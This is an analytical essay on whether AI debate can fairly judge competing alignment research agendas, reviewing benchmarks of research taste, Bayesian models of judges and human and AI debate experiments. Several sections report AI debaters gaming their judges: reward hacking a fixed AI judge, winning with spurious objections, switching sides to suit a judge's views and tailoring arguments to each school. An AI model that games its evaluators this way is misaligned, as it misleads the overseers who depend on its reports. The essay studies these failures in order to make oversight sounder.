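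The first group of causes also makes the 53% look less like a fundamental limit. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that solo reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Judges in an agenda debate would presumably have longer, and good debaters should catch misreadings. But it is less clear that more time would help with the other 44%.

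### Agreement is not accuracy

Baig and colleagues describe the 77% as the estimated accuracy of experienced researchers on their benchmark. Accuracy here means only matching other researchers' labels, and nobody carried out the projects to see which turned out better.

Agreement does limit accuracy from above. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two raters agree on a share A of the pairs. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy must therefore lie between

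(1 − A)/2 and (1 + A)/2.

With A = 0.77, the two researchers' average accuracy could be anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%. The upper limit shows that two researchers who disagree this often can't both be right nearly all the time, but the lower limit rules out very little.

Estimating the raters' accuracy from their agreement rate, A, requires an assumption about their errors. If the errors are independent and each rater is right with the same probability q, then A = q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 77% then implies that each rater is right about 87% of the time (or 13%, if both are usually wrong), and even 53% implies 62%. But the assumption fails if the raters share a bias. Two raters who always preferred the proposal with more experiments would agree every time, regardless of the experiments' value.

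Researchers may agree partly because they share a taste for novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The researchers' labels correlated fairly well with the models' answers on novelty (0.36 to 0.51) but only weakly with their answers on importance (0.07 to 0.23), and tended to go against the proposal that the models picked as more tractable. The researchers may have been judging well, since the instructions told them to mark down ideas that a well-known paper had already covered, and the models may be bad at recognising importance. But a shared taste for novelty would raise agreement whether or not it led researchers to better projects.

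Raters from the same school of thought may also agree because they share an outlook. If they all think that findings on current models will probably carry over to much stronger AI, they will agree more often about empirical projects, but they will all be wrong if the findings don't carry over.

### Disagreement within one school

Baig and colleagues recruited ten empirical researchers through the MATS research fellowship and Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and warn that they may not be representative of AI safety researchers in general. The proposals were similarly narrow, because the human-written originals covered three areas of empirical work and the selection process favoured drafts that resembled them. So the 53% and the 68% describe disagreement within prosaic alignment about projects that two people could finish in four months, not disagreement between schools of alignment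 research or about whole agendas.

A mixed panel would probably agree less on confident judgments, but agreement has little room to fall below 53% unless the schools' preferences are actually opposed. Excluding ties could also hide disagreement. Someone with Soares's standards might think that all three prompt-injection proposals miss the hard part of the problem and give each of them a 1. Those ties would be excluded, so the most serious objection to the proposals would not affect the agreement figure. A test that compares agreement within and between schools would need to keep such answers.

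The filters that raised agreement to 77% also removed most of the contested cases. After discussion, the researchers made 285 untied comparisons between proposals for the same question, and only 18 had both strong confidence and a gap of two points. Such filtering makes sense for a benchmark, which needs reliable labels. But organisers of an agenda debate can't drop a question because researchers are unsure about it, since that uncertainty is usually why they want the debate. For them, the unfiltered figure may better indicate how much the choice of judge matters.

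### Rating arguments

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rated arguments rather than conclusions. They focused on conceptual questions, where people have to rely on argument, as in Carlsmith's conceptual research.

The LMCA dataset consists of positions and critiques. A position is a text that makes a claim or argues for one, on a subject such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics or politics. A critique is an attempt to refute a position. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Centrality measures how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false, and strength measures how well the critique refutes those claims. The other scales are correctness, clarity, "dead weight" (irrelevant material), whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and an overall score.

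The product of centrality and strength is meant to measure how much the critique should lower a reader's confidence in the position. Suppose the position is that Z is 75% likely, because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would establish Z. If X is false, the probability of Z falls by a third, to 50%. A critique that attacks only X therefore has a centrality of about 1/3, however strong it is.

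One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, since the premise only describes what someone believes. Another critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. It got 0.95, 1 and 1. The raters could agree on these scores without settling whether anyone can ever derive an "ought" from an "is".

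In the 2025 paper, the dataset had 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 it had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques.

To test whether others would give similar ratings, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques, and two more rate some of them. The group then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing the results. They were told to change a rating only because of the arguments, not because others disagreed. On a measure that roughly averages the gaps between ratings across the scales, each person's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. The vast majority of large disagreements ended with all raters within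 0.3 of one another. These figures slightly overstate agreement because each person's own ratings are part of the average, but agreement also looks good without this effect. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated, his ratings differed from her first ones by 0.139, while those of GPT-5, the best AI model at the time, differed from them by 0.208.

Even so, LMCA mostly records one person's judgment. The cross-checks suggest that a few colleagues who helped develop a rubric can learn to apply it similarly. They don't show whether people with other views of philosophy or AI risk would give the same ratings, and Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

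### How closely AI models match the ratings

The best model on TASTE, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. Most of the other models were near chance. Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 10 points either way, so the ranking means little. They found that models kept rewarding proposals for answering the question, although the instructions said to judge the idea itself. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models rose by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals had answered the same question.

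The comparison between models and people is slightly uneven because the researchers who supplied the labels, unlike the models, had talked to a colleague first. In reply to a comment on *TASTE*, one of its authors conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

Models do better at matching the LMCA ratings than they do on TASTE. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports LMCA scores as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that noise in the human ratings limits even an excellent judge to about 85. LMCA makes up 60% of their Conceptual Reasoning Index, and the rest comes from a set of decision theory questions and a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent with each other. The top model in August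 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index, against an estimated ceiling of 91, and 51% on TASTE.

Part of the higher score may come from easy cues. Cooper and colleagues note that the model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style. This matters if developers train models on such ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning can bring out models' ability to evaluate conceptual reasoning, and suggests building reward models this way. A reward model trained on LMCA would mainly learn to predict Emery Cooper's ratings, including the effects of any blind spots she has.

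### Are arguments easier to judge than conclusions?

Cooper and colleagues mainly argue that, on philosophical questions, people agree more easily about arguments than about conclusions. If this is also true of alignment, agenda debates look more promising, since judges from different schools might agree about who argued better even if they preferred different agendas.

The paper's best evidence that raters agree more about arguments than about conclusions is a critique whose strength they largely agreed on, even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. Cooper and colleagues also found that differences of interpretation caused far more disagreement than differences over conclusions. However, they didn't ask the same people to rate the conclusions, so they can't directly compare agreement about conclusions with agreement about arguments. They rely instead on the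 observation that few big philosophical debates have been settled, while both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important.

TASTE offers a rough comparison, because deciding which of two proposals is better resembles judging a conclusion. If ratings followed a bell curve, LMCA's correlation of 0.85 would mean putting about 82% of pairs in the same order, or 0.65 after correcting for chance. The researchers who rated proposals in TASTE started at 0.06. The gap fits the thesis, but it could also arise because LMCA includes many plainly bad critiques, which are easy to tell from good ones, and gave its raters a much more detailed rubric. The two figures also measure different things. The 0.85 estimates how well an ideal judge would match expert ratings, some of them revised, while the 0.06 compares individuals' first impressions.

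The thesis is weakest when a critique depends on a contested premise. One position in LMCA is that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. One critique of this position is that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and the gap remained large after discussion because they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. Cooper and colleagues note that people's intuitions about such cases often correlate with their views on the conclusion. They add that when a critique simply denies a disputed premise, raters more or less have to decide the dispute themselves.

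Many arguments about alignment agendas are of this kind. One example is Soares's objection to the honesty agenda, that training current models to be honest won't keep a far more capable AI honest. Judges from both schools could agree that the objection is clear, sticks to one issue and would be very damaging if true, but to rate its correctness they would have to estimate how likely it is to be true. The rubric allows raters to use their own credence when an empirical claim is hard to check. A judge who thinks there is a 70% chance that honesty training will carry over would then give the objection about 0.3 for correctness, and one who puts the chance at 5% would give it 0.95. Both would be following the rubric, but they would be rating the objection by what they believed before they read it.

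## Whether a debate moves judges away from their prior beliefs

A debate gives judges more information than a single critique does, because they also hear a reply and whatever else each side thinks will help it win. Researchers have measured how far debates shift people's beliefs about subjects such as COVID-19 and supersonic aircraft. A simple model of the judge helps identify which of their findings matter for debates over alignment agendas.

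### A judge's odds before and after

Suppose a judge gives a probability of p that agenda X is better than agenda Y. The odds on X are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives

odds after the debate = odds before the debate × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio measures how much better the arguments fit one answer than the other. It is the probability of these arguments if X is better, divided by their probability if Y is better.

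If two judges with priors of 0.8 and 0.2 for X both see a likelihood ratio of 3 in its favor, the first judge's odds rise from 4 to 12 (a probability of 0.92) and the second's rise from 0.25 to 0.75 (a probability of 0.43). The judges are now closer together, but the second still votes for Y. A judge who starts out against X, with prior p, changes their vote only if the ratio is above (1 − p)/p, which is 4 for the second judge and 19 for one who starts at 0.05. If the reward depends only on the verdict, X's debater gains nothing from tripling the second judge's odds.

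If the second judge instead thinks the same arguments fit Y slightly better, and assigns them a likelihood ratio of 2/3, that judge ends at 0.14. The gap between the two judges then grows from 60 percentage points to 78, even though both have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

A school of thought can affect a judge's verdict in two ways, through its members' priors and through what they count as evidence. Only the effect of the priors shrinks with more evidence. If both judges hear four independent exchanges and assign each a likelihood ratio of 3, they end at 0.997 and 0.95, so their different priors matter little. If the second judge assigns each exchange a ratio of 2/3 instead, that judge ends at 0.05, and a longer debate increases the disagreement.

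The honesty agenda shows how two careful judges could arrive at different ratios. Let t again be the probability that results on current models carry over to much stronger AI. Suppose the team reports a sharp fall in false statements. If results carry over, say this report had a 90% chance of appearing if the method would keep a stronger AI honest, and a 10% chance if it wouldn't. If results don't carry over, the chance was 50% either way. The likelihood ratio is then

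(0.9t + 0.5(1 − t)) / (0.1t + 0.5(1 − t)).

The ratio is about 3.5 for a judge with t = 0.7 and about 1.1 for a judge with t = 0.05, so the experiment is hardly evidence for the second judge. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones. For the ratio to be below 1, a judge would need a further belief, for example that a sudden fall in detected lies is more likely when a method teaches models to lie well.

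In this example, the judges differ over evidence because of another belief, t, which the debaters can also argue about. That gives some hope that standards of evidence can change. But most of the available evidence about t comes from current systems, so the judges may well disagree about what it shows.

A judge who shares Soares and Fallenstein's distrust of very capable AI may discount the whole debate. If the AI could have made an equally convincing case for Y, the judge should give its case for X a likelihood ratio of about 1, which leaves their prior belief almost unchanged.

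Organisers can estimate the likelihood ratio a judge used by asking for a probability before and after the debate, converting both to odds, and dividing the second by the first. If judges from both schools used similar ratios, their remaining disagreement comes from their priors. People report probabilities imprecisely, so the comparison would need many judges.

### COVID-19 claims before believers and sceptics

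Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research panel. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Both groups judged claims with known answers, such as the true claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

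In each debate, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true. They could cite both reliable and unreliable sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after. Each method had 448 sessions, with these results for accuracy:

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
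|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate. Both groups gained 7 points in accuracy from before the debate to after it. The mainstream group's advantage is larger because consultancy made its judges less accurate. The sceptics' advantage could easily be chance (the text gives p = 0.2, although a caption gives p < 0.01).

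Both groups gained equally, as the model predicts if they read the arguments alike. On a measure that combines answers with confidence, they also moved towards the truth by nearly the same amount, 15.3 points for mainstream judges and 14.6 for sceptics. However, the groups had started out almost level, at 64% and 62%. Judges' general outlook on COVID-19 apparently had little to do with whether they were right about specific questions, such as cloth masks. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what happens when a judge's outlook favours the wrong answer.

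Confidence may be a better guide to the effect of a strong prior. Judges who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one in 62% of debates when their confidence was below 40%, in 50% when it was between 40% and 70%, and in 33% when it was above 70%. This also fits the model, since a more confident judge needs a larger ratio to change their vote, and judges in rival schools of alignment have had years to become confident.

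Judges can also change their minds too easily. In consultancy, where the consultant has no opponent, judges who had been right gave up the right answer 51% of the time when the consultant argued against it. By comparison, judges who had been wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer. Adding an opponent mainly helped judges keep correct answers. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 23% of consultancy sessions and 9% of debates.

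Some of debate's advantage over consultancy could come from practice or selection, because Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first and then invited back 51 of the judges for the debates, chosen partly for thoughtful engagement. A later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges on climate claims and reports that debate was 4 to 10% ahead of consultancy across COVID-19 and climate. The advantage on COVID-19 was 10%, so the advantage on climate was presumably smaller.

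### Judges whose outlook leads them astray

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues chose questions on which a false general belief makes a false specific answer more tempting. For example, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft may think that it only funded exploratory research on them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific question for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The participants were lay people, who each judged one debate.

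Accuracy among the 92 debate judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen judges switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Accuracy among the 80 consultancy judges fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 switching from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong.

Consultancy changed judges' minds more often than debate did (34 out of 80, against 23 out of 92) without making them more accurate. It also raised their average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 under debate. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that judges changed their answers more often after consultancy. Rating these methods by how far they move judges from their priors would therefore wrongly favor consultancy.

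The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit of debate. The debate judges happened to start about 10 points below the consultancy judges, so some of their improvement may be regression to the mean. In two other parts of the experiment, people also judged a debate alone before discussing it in a group, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose by about 10 points, from 48% to 59%.

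In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with a false general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with a true one. With about 45 people in each group, neither rise is statistically significant alone. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 28% to 44% among those with the false belief and from 65% to 70% among those with the true one. The gap between the groups therefore narrowed by 11 points, with a margin of error, by a rough calculation, of about 11 points either way. If the two groups had read the same arguments in opposite directions, the gap would have widened, and there is no sign of that here. But more than half the people with a false belief still gave the wrong answer after the debate.

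Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes the wider belief or only the answer to one question. Another 89 people heard a debate about one aspect of a topic and then answered a question about a different aspect. After the debate about flight policy, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4% after the debate, compared with 50.6% on the original question before it. The 95% confidence interval for the later figure, 49% to 67%, is too wide to show whether the wider belief changed. The distinction matters for alignment agendas because a judge could concede a point about one experiment without changing their view of the research programme behind it.

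Judges who felt sure after a debate were right more often. In a pool that combined the main debate condition with the group discussions, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% among judges who reported confidence of at least 75. This resembles the higher agreement among confident researchers in *TASTE*. Confidence could still mislead in disputes between schools if it mostly reflects how familiar a judge is with a line of argument.

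### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Asking AI models to judge from each school's point of view would be much cheaper than recruiting the researchers, but the results for AI judges give several reasons for caution.

In the study by Carro and colleagues, AI judges with no assigned belief often answered correctly without a debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.068), and accuracy changed little for most of the other models.

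Carro and colleagues then instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy after reading the debates rose from 91.4% to 93.4% under the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% under the false one. GPT-5.2's accuracy improved under the true belief and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% under the false one. With both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, judges given opposite beliefs moved further apart after reading the same debates, much like the two judges in the model who used ratios of 3 and 2/3. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

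These models were told to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may conflict, so some or even all of the movement may come from how each model resolved the conflict rather than from weighing evidence. A model told to judge as an agent-foundations researcher would face a similar choice between staying in character and following the argument.

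Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges a more detailed persona, which matched a particular human judge's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With debate, these judges were right about 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the people. Although the personas improved accuracy, the judges gave the same verdict as the people they were imitating in only 66% of debates, which was no better than GPT-4o without a persona (68%). Organisers who want to know what a school of alignment researchers would conclude need judges that reach the same verdicts as its members, and greater accuracy on checkable claims would not ensure that.

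### Beliefs about the AI that is arguing

A judge also has a prior about whether to trust the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied evaluators who knew that an AI model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They then chatted with a GPT-3.5 model and could revise their answers. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat.

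Recchia and colleagues measured shifts in belief in log-odds. People who only chatted moved towards the model's original answer by 1.60 on average (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 1.76), equivalent to seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5. Those who first read both sides moved by 1.07 (0.92 to 1.22), equivalent to a ratio of about 3.

If an adviser is right 75% of the time, its answer alone justifies a ratio of 0.75/0.25, or 3. The group that only chatted moved by more than that, but this doesn't prove that they were too trusting, because they knew only that the model was usually right, and the chats may have given them extra reasons. They had some ability to spot errors, but they still moved towards wrong answers. The ratio was about 4.5 when the model's original answer was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong.

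After the chats, people were right 71% of the time, up from about 55%, but the model alone would have scored 75%. Reading both sides gave no significant advantage overall. In an exploratory analysis, it made people more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. It also made their probabilities slightly worse calibrated, because the model was usually right and trusting it was a good policy in this experiment.

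Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught the model in contradictions or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against an AI that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

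People in the second study had more time and evidence. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received the model's suggestions about what to check. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, while the model's own answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

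The claim that evidence wears away a prior holds when the prior does not affect which evidence the judge looks for or how they read it. But a judge who researches an agenda after hearing which side the AI favours may mostly find support for that side.

In an agenda debate, the two schools could also react to the AI's opinion in opposite ways. Suppose the judges learn that the company's automated researchers proposed agenda X. One judge might take this as expert advice and raise the probability that X is better. Another, who worries that such systems have reasons to manipulate people, might lower it. Hiding which side the AI favours would avoid this, provided the judges couldn't guess.

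### From lay people to alignment researchers

All these findings come from other subjects, but the contrast between debate and consultancy seems the most likely to carry over to alignment agendas. People who heard a single advocate often changed their minds, in both directions, and became too confident. This doesn't seem specific to COVID-19 or aircraft, and it is a reason to prefer a debate about agendas to a pitch from one side.

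The gains in accuracy are less likely to carry over to debates over alignment agendas. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. Their participants had probably given little thought to aviation policy in the 1970s, whereas Christiano and Soares have both written detailed replies to the other side. If a judge has already taken an argument into account, hearing it again should not change their belief (a likelihood ratio of 1). A debater would need to make a new argument or show that the judge had misunderstood an old one. Very capable debaters might manage this, but these experiments didn't test it.

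Expertise should help alignment researchers notice bad arguments about their own field more quickly, but it also gives them more objections to raise when a good argument threatens their position. The closest evidence from alignment research is the brief discussions in *TASTE*, which did not raise agreement overall. However, those discussions took place within one school of thought and without AI debaters.

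The experiments with people also mainly tested the effect of priors, and barely tested disagreement over what counts as evidence. In one of Carro and colleagues' debates, an AI debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. People who had never heard of Concorde might doubt this, but nobody would deny that, if true, it shows that supersonic airliners existed. But the schools can agree on the honesty team's results and still dispute what they show. Ordinary bias may add to such disputes. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Deans-Browne and Singmann, whose title states that prior beliefs affect the perceived quality of everyday arguments more than the arguments' actual quality does.

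Carro and colleagues could conclude that debate had helped because they knew which switches were to the right answer. Agendas have no answer key, so if a debate changed the minds of 23 of 92 alignment researchers about one, the organisers wouldn't know whether it had helped. Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their experiment partly because a change of belief on such a question wouldn't show that anyone's judgment had improved. Even if the debate brought judges from both schools closer together, the same bad argument might have persuaded them all.

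## What debaters learn when they are trained on judges whose views are known

The debaters in those experiments had not trained on the judges they addressed. If organisers used agenda debates for training, the debaters would argue before the same kind of judge thousands of times, and training would reinforce whatever won. In the odds model, training would favour any argument to which this judge assigns a large likelihood ratio, whether or not it is sound.

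A debater arguing against the honesty agenda can tell a judge from agent foundations that honesty training wouldn't survive a sharp left turn, and tell a judge from the prosaic school that none of the tested models had a motive to lie. Both objections may be fair, and familiar terms help a judge understand them. But the agent foundations judge already expects a sharp left turn, so the debater never has to defend that premise, and its opponent has little to gain from attacking it. Both debaters do better by arguing within the judge's assumptions. They could therefore learn to avoid the point on which the schools disagree, whereas Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would steer towards the deciding point.

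### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Language models adapt to a judge even without such training. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), using questions that have no agreed answer. They started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on something the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer.

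For each belief, the researchers described a judge who would probably hold the opposite view. For example, when a model put duty above retribution, they described a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and asked which side it wanted to defend.

The models rarely abandoned their own view without a description of the judge, but switched sides much more often when given one, in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001 for each). Having an opponent didn't consistently reduce switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Training on a stubborn judge would lead both debaters to propose the judge's favourite agenda, and these models moved partway towards that behaviour after reading a short description. However, they had been instructed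 to convince the judge, which gave them a clear reason to switch.

The models then debated the questions in pairs, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Only the debaters saw the description of the judge. Carro and colleagues told Haiku to be analytical and objective, so the debaters were trying to please a different judge from the one deciding the debates. The experiment shows that models choose sides to suit a judge, but not whether this helps them win.

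When Haiku was the judge, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A simpler explanation is that Haiku may have shared most of the debaters' moral views, so that the side a debater believed in was usually the side Haiku already preferred. When the two debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, Haiku's verdicts on a question favoured the same side about 85% of the time on average, even though the debaters changed and each model argued both sides. Carro and colleagues suggest that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial role in this.

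A comparison of argument quality gave the opposite result. GPT-5 compared arguments that a single model had written for and against its own belief, and more often rated the ones against it as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Telling judges to reward the better-made argument would therefore not ensure that they reward sincerity. When the debaters took turns, Haiku favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models, which is a reason to have debaters write simultaneously.

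### Training against a fixed judge

Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's biases or errors instead of by being right. Untrained debaters may do this occasionally, but training searches for whatever persuades the judge most. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, therefore proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, which can be low even when the design does well on average.

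The effect is easiest to see with a single AI and no opponent. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school maths problems, with an AI judge's opinion as the only reward. The judge saw the problem and proposed solution, but not the correct answer. With one mid-sized judge, the acceptance rate for the larger model's answers rose from 69% to 90%, while their accuracy went from 61% to 59%. The title of a related paper by Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, describes this outcome. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 points.

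Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less in the end (a rank correlation of −0.69). Organisers of an agenda debate can't choose judges by this ability, because they have no answer key to test them against.

Adding an opponent can help. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is the standard method in which one AI learns from another's ratings. In the debate version, one copy of the model solved the problem and another criticised the solution. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that it won, and the critic received the rest.

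Under the standard method, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, though the peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra 2 points. Without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is safer.

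However, this result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues think such judge hacking is probably the default outcome unless developers restrict the players. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The starting model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had earlier given the first demonstration that debate training can make judges more accurate, after a previous attempt found no significant gain.

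Training also overrode the debaters' instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution. Both kinds ended up equally adversarial because they were trained on the same reward. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems instead, because that won more often. Telling agenda debaters to be fair to both schools would probably have little lasting effect if one-sided arguments won more debates.

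If debaters trained with prosaic alignment researchers as judges start to win more often, organisers can't easily tell whether the debaters have found better arguments or learned what those judges like to hear. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible argument on subjective questions than in maths. Their blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adds that convincing an AI judge is often easier than doing a fuzzy task properly. They hope debate will help with such tasks, but they haven't yet shown that it does.

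### When tailoring pays

Whether debaters learn to tailor their arguments to a school depends on who judges them. As an invented example, suppose the opponent's arguments stay the same and an argument tailored to school A wins 80% of debates before judges from A and 30% before judges from B. An argument tailored to B does the reverse, and a neutral argument wins 60% before either group.

If a share x of the judges comes from A and the debater doesn't know who will judge, an argument tailored to A wins with probability

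0.8x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.5x.

This exceeds 0.6 only when x is above 0.6. By symmetry, tailoring to B pays only when x is below 0.4.

| Judges from A | Tailored to A | Tailored to B | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| 70% | 65% | 45% | 60% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| 30% | 45% | 65% | 60% |

When between 40% and 60% of judges are from A, training would favour the neutral argument. But if the debater can tell who is judging, it can choose the matching argument and win 80% of the time, whatever the mix. This raises its expected reward, 2P − 1, from 0.2 to 0.6. Training with a mixed set of judges whose identities the debater knows would therefore teach it to tailor its argument to each judge's school.

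### Mixing the judges

Organisers could draw on both schools in roughly equal numbers. This works in the example because tailoring costs the debater more support in one school than it gains in the other. If h is the tailored argument's win rate before the school it suits, l its win rate before the other school and n the neutral argument's win rate, tailoring pays when the favoured school's share of the judges is above

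(n − l) / (h − l).

Suppose judges from B don't much mind arguments tailored to A, so l is 0.45 instead of 0.3. The threshold falls to 43%, and tailoring beats the neutral argument even when judges are split equally between the two schools. In general, when the average of h and l is higher than n, the neutral argument is never the best choice, whatever the mix of schools.

Mixing also does nothing about weaknesses that both schools share. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises a theoretical paper from 2026 in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They think diverse juries may reduce this risk, but not if most jurors share the error. How a jury's votes are combined also matters.

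Different AI judges may share weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained on an AI judge learned to produce misleading outputs that the judge rated highly. These outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark scored by AI judges. A panel of two AI judges, one playing an agent-foundations researcher and the other a prosaic researcher, might therefore offer less protection than it appears to.

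Even when mixing judges from both schools works, it only removes the reward for tailoring arguments to the judge's views. A neutral argument could win 60% of debates with judges from each school because it is sound, or because it is too vague for either school to object to.

### Hiding who is judging

The models in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment rarely changed sides when they had no description of the judge, so withholding the description seems worthwhile. The later study of supersonic aircraft and other technologies withheld the judges' beliefs from its debaters.

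But debaters can learn about judges from rewards alone. The models in Wang's experiment learned to satisfy a judge without being given any description of its weaknesses. If 70% of an agenda debate's judges come from A, a debater can learn that arguments suited to A win more often without knowing who the judges are. Hiding judges' identities therefore helps only when the mix of judges is already reasonably balanced.

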